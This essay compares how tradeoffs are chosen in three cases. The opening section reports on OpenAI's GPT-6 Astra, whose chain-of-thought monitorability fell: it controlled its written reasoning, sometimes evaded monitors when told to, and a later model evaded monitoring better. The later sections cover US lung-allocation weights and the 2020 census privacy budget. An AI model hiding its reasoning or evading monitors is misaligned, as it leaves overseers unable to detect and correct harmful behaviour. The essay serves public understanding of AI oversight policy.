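In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, and judged that such control was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being. That judgment lasted about six months, until OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its new flagship model, reported that monitorability had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

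Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning that a task required. OpenAI's monitors, which also read the model's actions, did much better than monitors that read only the reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two abilities that could make monitoring harder. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. When no written reasoning was allowed, Astra could solve 30.9-minute competition math problems half the time, while Sol could do the same for 3.6-minute problems. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It had little time for testing, ran no tests on agents, and made no claim about Astra's overall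 monitorability.

Whether a company can restore the lost readability depends on why it was lost. Astra uses *recurrent depth*, a design that processes the same text several times before writing the next piece, so more of the work is hidden. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that monitorability was falling for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, growing ability probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the drop was much larger than earlier trends predicted. If ability is the main cause, each stronger model will probably be harder to monitor from the start, and the tax will keep rising. If design or training choices are the cause, a laboratory could reverse them and measure what it loses.

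OpenAI has since reported evidence for both explanations in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November. The researchers studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale, but they call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. The business site Inc. Russia reports that in some of the researchers' tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

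### Who saw the alternatives

OpenAI's 2025 chart lays out the options, but they were research models. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison shows how far monitorability has fallen, but not what the alternatives were. People choosing among the options would want to see Astra compared with a version without recurrent depth, or with a smaller model given more time to reason, along with the cost of each.

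OpenAI's staff may have seen such a comparison. Pachocki's remarks suggest that they kept recurrent depth low partly to protect monitorability. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. So OpenAI mapped the tradeoff, chose among the options, and designed the metric.

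Outsiders can also see less of the reasoning itself. The AI Security Institute expected to work from the summaries of Astra's reasoning that OpenAI provides to users, but up to 80% of them were missing in the institute's longest simulated cyberattacks.

Employees can argue for the more readable option, but they may risk their jobs by doing so. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, they had warned that a recent design change might make it easier for OpenAI's models to hide how they reason. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to their safety concerns. The three dispute this account.

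### A known price and an uncertain benefit

The people choosing also need to know how valuable a gain in monitorability is, which is much harder to estimate than what they give up for it. OpenAI's evaluations cover sycophancy, bias, cheating and several other behaviors, but the company acknowledges that many remain untested and that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Monitorability also varies between behaviors, and was very low on one test of sycophancy, so average monitorability is weak evidence about a threat that nobody has thought to test for.

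A fall in monitorability can distort other measurements. OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the key evidence for Astra's good behavior came from reading its chain of thought. Astra may have received fewer flags because it behaves better or because its reasoning is harder to read.

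Even with perfect measurements, a company and the public could reach different answers. Suppose the readable option costs $50 million a year more to run and raises the chance of catching a dangerous action in time from 70% to 85%. If there is a 1% chance each year of an action that would cause $100 billion of damage, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.15 × $100 billion, or $150 million, and the public should want the company to pay. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the damage, its own expected benefit is $30 million, and the cheaper option looks better to it. If the yearly chance of such an action is 0.1%, the total expected benefit is only $15 million, which is less than the cost even for the public. The company would pay the extra $50 million in either case, and nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

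Competition makes it more tempting to give up readable reasoning. The Mint column *Caution* accuses OpenAI of accepting less oversight in return for a commercial advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because rivals might adopt the technique and take it further. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable when its rivals don't may also lose customers to them, and then its restraint protects fewer people.

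A company has selfish reasons to spend something on readable reasoning. It needs to find its own models' faults, and customers won't want agents that do damage nobody can explain. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. These incentives probably keep a company from adopting completely unreadable reasoning, but its accounts still leave out the benefit to everyone else.

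### Committing to a minimum

The best argument for measuring the tax anyway is that a company can make a public promise about a number. If the tests are published, a laboratory could commit to releasing no model that scores below, say, 0.7, and outsiders could hold it to that. This floor should apply at every reasoning effort the company sells, since a model might pass after long reasoning and fail after brief reasoning. It may also have to rise over time because, as Carroll notes, the same remaining misalignment becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. The company would also have to say what happens when it corrects the metric, as Guan and colleagues did in April.

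In 2025 researchers from several rival laboratories asked for less than this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Pachocki signed, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the paper also asked developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI has done this. In April 2026 it promised to publish monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. It also released most of its test data so that other developers could do the same.

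OpenAI came closer to setting a floor in September. In the Astra card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company pledges that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. The pledge doesn't include a specific limit. Carroll has called for shared bounds across the industry, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help create a common standard. Pachocki wants governments to require safety bars for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, public agencies or international bodies.

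In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring "in some tests". The September pledge named no limit, so an outsider could not judge from it how close the new model came to one.

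## Weighing the criteria for allocating donor lungs in the United States

The way the United States set its rule for allocating donor lungs is probably closer to the proposed division of labor than any of the AI cases. A committee decided what mattered, researchers at MIT computed the tradeoffs, and the committee chose after seeing them. The committee belonged to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees the country's transplants. The nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) ran the network under a federal contract at the time, and volunteers, including transplant doctors and patients, sat on its committees.

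### From categories to a score

Until March 2023, the rules sorted patients into 36 categories and offered each lung to everyone in one category before moving to the next. Within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, for example, patients with the donor's blood type came before patients with a different but compatible type. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing paper for OPTN's board, points out that a much sicker patient with a compatible blood type 251 miles away could not move ahead of a patient with an identical type 249 miles away.

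The new rule gives every patient one score:

score = w<sub>1</sub> × urgency + w<sub>2</sub> × survival after transplant + w<sub>3</sub> × difficulty of matching + w<sub>4</sub> × being under 18 + w<sub>5</sub> × past organ donation + w<sub>6</sub> × closeness to the donor.

Each criterion has a rating from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 100. Urgency depends on how much of the next year the patient would probably survive without a transplant. The second criterion depends on how much of the next five years the patient would probably survive with one. Difficulty of matching covers blood type, height, and antibodies that would attack many donors' organs.

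Suppose patient X would live about 30 of the next 365 days without a transplant and 1,100 of the next 1,826 days with one. Patient Y would live 180 days without a transplant and 1,500 with one. Under the 2023 weights, X gets about 19 points for urgency and 15 for survival, for a total of 34, and Y gets 4 and 21, for a total of 25. If they are alike in other ways, X is about 9 points ahead, and being two miles farther from the donor hospital makes almost no difference.

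The rating scales matter as much as the weights. The urgency scale gets steeper as expected survival shortens, so a patient whose expected survival falls from 365 days to 180 gains about 4 points, while one whose survival falls from 180 days to 30 gains about 15. The committee and UNOS designed these scales before the MIT team computed any tradeoffs.

### Drawing the curves

The committee first looked at the weights implied by the old rules. One analysis found that, for adult donors, the rules ranked patients roughly as if distance carried 81% of the weight. The committee then ran an exercise in which 196 people, including patients and transplant professionals, compared the criteria two at a time, and a standard calculation turned their answers into weights. Most participants gave distance little weight, except those associated with organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and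 place them with patients. The middle column below shows the committee's own answers, from an OPTN (2021) presentation.

| Criterion | Implied by old rules | Committee's exercise | Adopted for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 10% with the next row | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | Included above | 13% | 25% |
| Difficulty of matching | 5% (blood type only) | 17% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 4% (age) | 31% | 20% |
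| Past organ donation | None | 4% | 5% |
| Distance | 81% | 6% | 10% |

OPTN's committees predict what a set of weights would produce with a simulator that replays past donations and waiting lists under a proposed rule. The simulator is slow, so committees have usually tried a few rules, looked at the results and tried again. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues) reports that the kidney rule took about a decade and well over 30 simulated options. For lungs, the first round of simulations covered only four sets of weights, with distance weighted at 6% in two of them and at 11% and 40% in the others.

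The MIT team, which included Theodore Papalexopoulos, Dimitris Bertsimas and Nikolaos Trichakis, worked with UNOS staff to fill in the rest. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, ran each through the simulator 20 times, and fitted simple formulas that predicted 47 outcomes directly from the weights. On data the team had held back, the formulas explained between 85% and 99% of the variation in each outcome. The team could therefore use them as stand-ins for the simulator and search for the best weights in seconds. For the most important curve, they solved

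minimize deaths(w) subject to distance(w) ≤ D and gap<sub>g</sub>(w) ≤ gap<sub>g</sub>(old rules) for each g.

Here w is the set of weights, deaths(w) is the number of patients who die on the waiting list, and distance(w) is the median distance a lung travels. Each gap is a difference in transplant rates between groups of patients, such as those with different blood types. Solving the problem for many values of D gives a curve of deaths against distance.

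Some other weights gave fewer deaths than the old rules at the same travel distance. Along the curve, deaths fell quickly as lungs traveled farther, then more slowly once the weight on distance dropped below about 10%. The bend appeared in the same place when the team replaced distance with transport cost or with the share of lungs that would fly.

The team also built a dashboard, described in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023). A user sets targets and the dashboard returns the weights that come closest to meeting them, so people without technical training could explore the frontier a step at a time. In one example, the user asked for the fewest deaths with a median distance of at most 200 miles and no loss for young children, and simulated deaths fell from 1,077 to 932.

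### How the committee used them

The committee gave distance a weight of 10%, more than its own exercise had suggested. According to the OPTN (2021) summary of a March 25 meeting, a member asked whether it was acceptable to depart from the exercise and was told that the committee was combining several kinds of evidence, none of which decided the matter alone.

The committee changed its mind most clearly about the weight for children. Earlier work had suggested that a weight of about 30% would put every child ahead of every adult. For each weight on being under 18, the MIT team searched for the other weights that would be worst for young children and plotted the resulting transplant rate. A weight of about 10% was enough to match children's access under the old rules, and the rate rose little beyond 15% to 20%. When a member asked whether 30% was higher than necessary, the researchers said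 it was. The committee chose 20%, the cautious end of the range, after hearing that the simulations didn't fully capture which offers patients would accept. This left more points for other patients, including short women, whom a very high weight for children might have disadvantaged.

The committee departed from the MIT analysis on how much weight to give difficulty of matching. The analysis found that any weight might widen the gaps between blood types, and suggested a weight of zero. Members worried about patients with type O blood, who can receive only type O lungs and must compete for them with patients of every other blood type. The committee chose 15%, a third of it for blood type, partly to allow for organ acceptance decisions that the model might not capture. Papalexopoulos and colleagues later wrote that the committee had adopted their recommendation on this weight, but the summary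 of the March meeting doesn't support that very well.

A separate group, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, then tested the leading options on more recent patients than the MIT team's, who dated from 2009 to 2011. It confirmed the bend at 10% and projected a bigger fall in waiting-list deaths, about 40% compared with MIT's 20%. But the two groups' projections differed on distance. On the MIT curve, a 10% weight meant a median journey of about 175 miles, close to the distance under the old rules. According to Lease (2021), in *Changes in Lung Allocation*, a presentation by the committee's chair, the registry's simulation had the median rising from 195 miles to 353 as deaths fell from 435 to 260. The share of lungs that would fly fell slightly, from 81% to 79%. On that evidence the new rule wasn't better than the old one on every criterion, because it saved lives partly by sending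 lungs much farther. The board's briefing paper reported the longer distances, so its members could see them when they chose.

The arrangement suited this problem unusually well. There were only six weights, and they had to add up to 100, so 10,000 random samples covered the possible combinations well. OPTN's committees had been using simulators of this kind for about 15 years, and a second group could rerun the simulations for the important options. The committee published summaries of its meetings and a public tool that showed how different weights would reorder sample patients. It accepted comments for two months in 2021, and OPTN (2021) reported general support along with requests for careful monitoring. The board approved the rule that December.

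Papalexopoulos and colleagues say their method made a potentially contentious discussion collegial. They are describing their own work, and several of them were UNOS staff, but the summaries show that members questioned the analysis and sometimes overrode it.

### What the committee had already settled

The largest ethical question was probably how to weigh the sickest patients against those who would live longest after a transplant. The curve of deaths against distance didn't show the effect of changing that balance, because the committee had told the MIT team to give the two criteria equal weight at every point. The old score gave urgency twice the weight of survival, and the committee's own exercise gave it nearly twice the weight. The committee had both ratios tested in the official simulator and adopted equal weights.

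Choosing deaths on the waiting list as the axis favored urgency, since those deaths go down when the sickest patients get lungs first. The MIT team didn't use deaths after transplant because they depend partly on each hospital's skill, which the data don't record well. That is a good statistical reason, but the most prominent curve therefore left out the other half of the tradeoff.

Measuring survival over a longer period favors younger patients, though the choice of period also looked technical. The committee had planned to use the first year after a transplant, then switched to the first five while the first simulations were running. Participants in the exercise had objected that one year was too short, and the registry found it could predict five-year survival about as reliably. Suppose a younger patient would live 350 of the first 365 days after a transplant and an older one 340. At a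 weight of 25, the difference is 0.7 points. If they would live 1,500 and 1,100 days of the first five years, it is 5.5 points. OPTN's (2021) summary of the March 31 meeting shows that the committee saw this effect and kept the longer period. The official simulation of the new rule projected fewer transplants for patients 65 and over.

Other limits predated the committee's work. Federal regulations require OPTN to make the best use of organs and to share them over as broad an area as feasible, which restricts how much geography can count. The simulator also includes only people on the waiting list. When members asked about access for people who live far from a transplant hospital, someone pointed out that the data left out anyone who never got onto the list.

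### After the launch

The new rule took effect on March 9, 2023. The 20% and 40% decreases are projections, and the first corrections to the rule dealt with things the simulator had modeled poorly.

In September 2023 OPTN changed the points for blood type to improve access for type O patients. Trichakis had said in MIT Sloan's announcement that the new system would probably be fairer across blood groups. Registry staff had warned the committee in March 2021 that the new rule would change which offers hospitals accepted, in ways that were hard to model. That may explain part of the problem with type O patients' access, and the members who worried about these patients had good reason to.

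The second problem was that people sometimes offered organs to someone other than the next patient on the list. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN documented a rise in these out-of-sequence allocations. The rise coincided with the new lung rule, though that doesn't prove the rule caused it. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) suggests that out-of-sequence allocations may also have hidden the effect of the blood-type correction. On November 20 the board raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion, so that lungs would travel shorter distances and fewer hospitals would appear near the top of each list.

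The same decision replaced the rating scale for distance, which made a much bigger difference for faraway patients. The table shows how many points a patient loses compared with one at the donor's hospital, calculated from the formulas in the update.

| Distance in nautical miles | Points lost, 2023 rule | Points lost, revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 11.3 |

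The weight rose by half, but the penalty at 1,000 miles quadrupled, which a comparison of the two sets of weights alone would not show.

The MIT curve did not show how hard a rule is to carry out. The people from organ procurement organizations who gave distance more weight in 2020 may have been thinking of that difficulty, but they were a small part of a small sample. A rule that needs more hospitals and longer flights can look better in a simulator that offers every lung in ranked order than it does in practice, when a tired coordinator has to place a lung at 3 a.m.

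The board used an emergency procedure, so it decided first and promised public comment within six months of the change taking effect. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. The American Society of Transplantation (2021) had asked how OPTN would handle public comment on later changes. A rule made of weights is easy to revise, which helps when the first version has faults, but the people revising it can also skip steps that made the first version legitimate. OPTN started a new monitoring period on May 7, 2026, and plans to compare deaths, transplant rates and distances with those under each earlier version.

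### Choosing between points that no scale ranks

The bend in the distance curve made it easier to choose the weight on distance. Suppose that lowering the weight to 10% adds 2 miles to the median journey for each additional patient saved, and lowering it further adds 20 miles for each. Anyone willing to add between 2 and 20 miles per patient saved would choose 10%, so people with very different values could agree on the weight.

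The choice between urgency and years of life is harder. Suppose a committee member has seen every simulated outcome and finds neither ratio better. She would still find neither better if one of them saved one more patient, so by the test Wang uses, the two aren't equal either, and it's not obvious what she is doing when she votes for one.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that a person facing such options can commit to one of them, and that the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. On this view, the member is helping to decide whether the country's transplant system will put rescue or years of life first, rather than estimating a correct ratio.

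This is more convincing for someone choosing a career than for a committee, because a person who commits to being a poet lives with the result, while a committee's commitment affects patients. A 68-year-old who ranks lower because of it can fairly ask for a reason that was already valid before the vote. The published summaries, the comment period and the chance to revise the rule seem a better answer to him than the committee's commitment.

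Wang agrees with Chang that deliberation can give someone a preference where she had none, even without new facts, and calls this *resolving* a hard choice. Picking an option at random leaves the choice as hard as it was. Wang argues that current AI agents can pick an option but can't resolve a hard choice, because they can't revise their own objectives as people do.

Wang tentatively suggests giving an AI several slightly different, reasonable sets of weights so that it can tell hard choices from easy ones, which it can't do from a frontier alone. If the same option scores best under every set, the AI can take it; otherwise, it can pass the choice to a person. Suppose reasonable people would add between 5 and 20 miles to the median journey to save one patient. A rule that saves 50 more patients but adds 100 miles is worth adopting at both ends of that range. A rule that saves 10 more patients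 for the same distance is worth adopting at 20 miles per patient but not at 5, so the choice is hard.

However, someone has to set the range. If it ran from 11 miles to 20, the rule that saves 10 more patients would come out ahead across the whole range, and nobody would ask a person to choose. The method needs exact limits on which weights are reasonable, and those limits are about as hard to justify as a single correct set of weights. If an AI set the limits, it would decide which choices people got to make.

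## The privacy setting of the 2020 United States census

The lung committee compared rules by quantities that its members already understood, such as deaths and miles. For the 2020 census, a committee inside the US Census Bureau had to decide how accurate the published tables should be and how well they should protect the privacy of the people counted. Its measure of privacy had an exact mathematical definition, but few users of the tables could tell what a given value meant.

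### How tables reveal individual answers

Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would identify a person's answers, but totals and averages can still reveal them. Suppose three people live on a census block, the smallest area the Bureau reports on. The tables give their average age as 40 and their median age as 35, and show that the oldest is 45 years older than the youngest. The three ages add up to 120 and the middle one is 35, so the other two add up to 85. Since those two differ by 45, the residents are 20, 35 and 65. Someone with a commercial list of names, addresses and ages could then match each record to a name and learn whatever else the tables contain about that person, such as race.

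Computer scientists proved in 2003 that this kind of reconstruction works in general if an agency publishes enough accurate statistics. In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) count more than 7.7 billion statistics that the Bureau published from the 2010 census, or about 25 for each of 309 million people. John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist at the time.

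From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on *swapping*, which exchanges the records of unusual households with those of households nearby. It kept the details secret so that attackers couldn't use them to undo the protection, but this also kept users from calculating how much error swapping added. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau decided in 2017 that the older methods wouldn't withstand known attacks, and it replaced them with random noise of a known size.

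### Epsilon

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can affect what an agency publishes. Let D and D′ be two versions of the census that differ in one person's record, and let M be a procedure, partly random, that turns a census into published tables. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible tables,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The parameter ε (epsilon) is the *privacy-loss budget*. When ε is zero, a person's answers don't affect the probability of any given set of tables, so the tables reveal nothing about her, but they are useless. A larger ε allows more accurate tables and weakens the protection.

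The simplest way to meet the definition is to add random noise whose average size is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one person can change the statistic. One more resident changes a block's population by one, so Δ is 1. For a block of 40 people, the results would be as follows.

| ε | Average error in the count | Chance of an error above 3 | Most that the count can multiply an attacker's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
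| 0.25 | 4 people | 47% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 people | 22% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 person | 5% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 people | 0.2% | 7.4 |

If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person lives on the block, the count can raise that to at most 62% at ε = 0.5 and 88% at ε = 2. Doubling ε halves the average error but squares the figure in the last column.

Budgets also add up, so an agency can track the total for everything it has published. Two tables about the same people with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 2. The agency can also publish its method and the amount of noise without weakening the protection, which it couldn't do with swapping.

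### A curve and a committee

Abowd and Schmutte treat the agency's decision as choosing a point on a curve of accuracy against privacy loss. Computer science can provide the curve, but they say it can't determine which point an agency should pick. They call that a social choice because everyone shares the same tables and the same protection. The best point is where the public values a little more accuracy exactly as much as the privacy it would lose to get it.

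The researchers' worked example is federal funding for about 13,000 school districts, allocated by the number of disadvantaged children in each. Noise in the counts would give some districts too much and others too little. They value privacy at $1,400 per child, roughly the average loss to a victim of identity theft. If privacy and accurate funding count equally, the best ε is 2.52, and the typical error is $2,509 per district, or about 70 cents per student. If accuracy gets more weight because misallocation affects the whole population, the best ε is 4.74 and the typical error is $1,334. At an ε of 0.1, closer to what privacy advocates usually recommend, the typical error is about $63,000.

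In this model, the best ε varies inversely with the cube root of the value people place on privacy. If the $1,400 figure were ten times too high, the best ε would rise only from 2.52 to about 5.4. But the example covers one use of one statistic. Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that there is virtually no evidence on the social value of public statistics, and little on what people would pay for privacy. They present the method as a guide to how agencies should choose, not a description of current practice.

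The Bureau divided the work this way. Its scientists built the TopDown Algorithm, and the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of Bureau leaders, set the total budget and its division among the tables. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, write that setting these values "is (or should be) the job of policymakers."

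The committee did not compare social benefits, though. It generally set a minimum accuracy and asked for the smallest privacy loss that would meet it. The Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* describes one target, which concerned the largest demographic group's share of an area's population. The new system's figure had to be within five percentage points of the 2010 figure at least 95% of the time. A drop from 52% to 48% would meet the target, although the group would lose its majority, which can matter a great deal under the Voting Rights Act.

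### From 4.5 to 19.61

Before making its final decision, the Bureau ran its new system on the 2010 census answers and released the results as demonstration data. The budgets below come from a Bureau memo on its 2018 test, its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), and its announcement of the final settings (Census Bureau, 2021).

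| Version | ε for people | ε for housing | Total | e<sup>ε</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 test | – | – | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Four demonstration releases, October 2019 to November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Demonstration release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | about 200,000 |
| Final redistricting tables, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | about 330 million |

The Bureau says it held the budget only "roughly" constant over the first four releases, so the figures in that row may not be exact for each one. It kept the budget steady to see whether changes to the algorithm improved accuracy at the same level of privacy. This was a sensible way to test the algorithm, but the Bureau had tuned those releases for privacy and expected to use a much higher budget in the end, so many users were judging an option that it didn't plan to adopt.

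After more than 600 test runs, the committee chose 12.2 for the April release. The Bureau reported that this setting fully met its accuracy targets for redistricting, so the floor alone doesn't explain the final increase of 7.41. The increase came after users of the April data asked for more accuracy. Some wanted better figures on race and ethnicity, and others on towns, tracts or housing occupancy. Some pointed out that the figures for tribal areas were less accurate than in earlier releases.

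The Bureau met part of this demand by improving the algorithm, for example by changing how it grouped tribal areas. It met much of the rest by using more of the budget, mainly for population totals and for race and ethnicity in block groups (clusters of blocks) and larger areas. The Bureau refused requests for nearly perfect block data, saying such data would make it impossible to protect anyone's answers.

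Almost all the pressure was for more accuracy, which meant a larger ε. Demographers can see that a town's count is wrong and complain, but people can't see that a larger ε has made their own answers slightly easier to guess. Privacy advocates might have argued for a smaller ε, but most of them stayed out of the public debate. When every organized user asks for more accuracy and the total ε isn't fixed, a committee can satisfy many of them at once by raising it.

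Users also saw little of the tradeoff curve. In April the Bureau promised two versions of the demonstration data, one at the old privacy budget and one at the new. The committee made its final decision on June 8, and users then asked how they could tell what it would do to the data. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021) provided error figures on July 1, the day of a webinar and three weeks after the decision.

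### Dividing the budget

The accuracy of each table depends on how the Bureau divides the total budget. Suppose it has an ε of 1 to divide between two tables. One counts each block's residents by race, for drawing voting districts, and the other counts each county's residents by year of age, for planning schools and care homes. With the simple noise described earlier, the average error in each count would be as follows.

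| ε for race by block | ε for age by county | Average error, race by block | Average error, age by county |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25 people | 5 people |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 people | 2 people |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 people | 1.25 people |

All three divisions have the same total and none dominates another. An error of five people hardly matters in a county's total population, but it matters a lot in a count of the 12 women aged 85 in a rural county.

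The real census involved a similar conflict. Abowd and colleagues explain that people drawing districts need accuracy in the smallest areas and in detailed categories of race and ethnicity, while the Bureau's yearly population estimates need accuracy in larger areas and by year of age. The committee had to divide the budget among six levels of geography, from the whole country down to the block, and then among the tables at each level. This division mostly determined who would get useful data, although the total budget got most of the public attention.

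The redistricting tables were only the first release. The committee later set separate parameters for a file on age, sex and housing that the Bureau published in 2023. The privacy loss from further releases adds to the loss from the first.

The committee kept each state's population exact because the state's seats in the House of Representatives depend on it. It also kept exact counts of the housing units on each block and of each type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories. An exact figure has an infinite ε, so the Bureau left these figures out of the privacy budget. The Bureau had also kept county populations exact in its 2018 test, and the population of every block exact in 2010. A different list of exact figures would have changed both the privacy and the accuracy of the result without changing the reported total ε.

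### What 19.61 means

The press explained ε as a dial, with more privacy at the low end and more accuracy at the high end, which is correct but doesn't show whether 19.61 is a good setting. The Bureau's own explanation could mislead. In April 2021 it told users trying to understand the gain in accuracy that the scale was logarithmic, so each extra point was an exponential increase. This is true of the privacy guarantee but not of accuracy. Raising ε from 4 to 10.3 multiplies e<sup>ε</sup> by about 540 but only cuts the simple kind of noise to about two-fifths of its former size.

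The Bureau used a different kind of noise and measured privacy loss in another unit, ρ (rho), with a final total of 2.63, so the quoted number was a conversion. Each value of ρ corresponds to a curve of guarantees, which pairs every ε with a small probability that the protection is weaker than that ε indicates. The Bureau quoted the ε for a probability of one in ten billion. Abowd and colleagues write that it quoted a single pair partly because the fuller account is harder to explain to policymakers, and they warn that this pair gives a very incomplete picture. Specialists had trouble too, and the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes that the panel withdrew a statement about likelihood ratios from its appendix on the subject after the first version came out.

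Critics objected to the Bureau's high ε, and an expert witness in a lawsuit against the new system told the press that the inventors of differential privacy regard such a value as pointless. The criticism is partly unfair because ε limits the worst case. It covers all the redistricting tables together and holds even against an attacker who already knows everyone else's answers, so the real risk to most people could be much lower. But a guarantee that allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of 330 million provides very little protection by itself, and any further protection depends on facts about real attackers that ε leaves out by design.

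The Bureau could have reported how many people in 100 an attacker would correctly identify at each setting. Users would have understood that figure immediately, but it would have been less exact because it would have depended on guesses about what attackers know and how they work.

### Removing negative people

Noise can turn a count of zero into minus two, but the Bureau's software for making tables accepted only counts that were whole numbers, zero or above. The TopDown Algorithm therefore adjusted the noisy figures until no count was negative or fractional and every table agreed with the others. This *post-processing* doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it added further errors.

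Suppose 1,000 blocks have no residents of a certain race, and the Bureau adds noise with an average size of 2 to each count. About half the results are negative. If the Bureau sets those to zero and keeps the positive ones, the 1,000 empty blocks gain about 1,000 people in total. Because the state's total has to stay exact, counts elsewhere in the state have to fall by the same amount. Early versions of the system inflated the counts of sparsely populated areas in roughly this way.

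Abowd and colleagues say that controlling these errors was the hardest part of the work, and attribute them to the decision to produce whole-person records rather than to differential privacy. At one stage they found a range in which a larger budget gave less accurate tables because of how the program rounded its results. Any setting in that range was dominated. They fixed this by making the program keep totals, as well as individual counts, close to their unrounded values.

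The Bureau's requirements made some bias unavoidable. Raising ε was one way to reduce it, since less noise means fewer negative counts to remove. Part of the final budget therefore compensated for an earlier decision about the format of the data, which the Bureau had made mainly because it lacked the time and money to rebuild its other software.

### Two ideas of a true count

In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), danah boyd of Microsoft Research, who had done four years of fieldwork among people involved with the census, and Jayshree Sarathy, who works on differential privacy at Harvard, argue that the two sides of the dispute disagreed about what a census count is. The Bureau's scientists saw published figures as estimates that already contained many errors, and noise as one more error, which they could at least measure. Many users saw the figures as the true count and were angry to learn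 that the Bureau had been altering the data since 1990.

The misunderstanding began in July 2018, when the Bureau asked people which census data they used so that it could design the system around their needs. Bouk and boyd, in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, point out that the request didn't mention the coming change of method. Users replied that they needed all of the data, which didn't help the Bureau divide a limited privacy budget.

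The demonstration data then made things worse. The Bureau could compare them with its confidential records, but outsiders had only the published 2010 tables, which contained errors from swapping, so any difference they found could have come from either method. The Bureau explained this repeatedly, although its own redistricting test used the published tables as the benchmark.

The same problem affected the argument over voting districts. One early study had found that the new system wouldn't harm redistricting. In 2021 a group of political scientists and statisticians, several of them at Harvard, reported that it would, and newspapers covered their working paper. Other researchers, some also at Harvard, replied that the group had treated the swapped data as the truth. *Science Advances* published the study anyway. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) later responded to boyd and Sarathy in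 *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, emphasizing that their main goal was to evaluate a policy.

They have a reasonable point, because anyone deciding whether to replace one method with another needs to know how the results would differ, even if neither method gives the truth. The objection about swapping also applies to only part of the data. The Bureau didn't alter the total or voting-age population of any block in 2010, so outsiders could use its published figures for those comparisons. They had no unaltered figures for race and ethnicity, so a difference there doesn't show which method was further from the truth.

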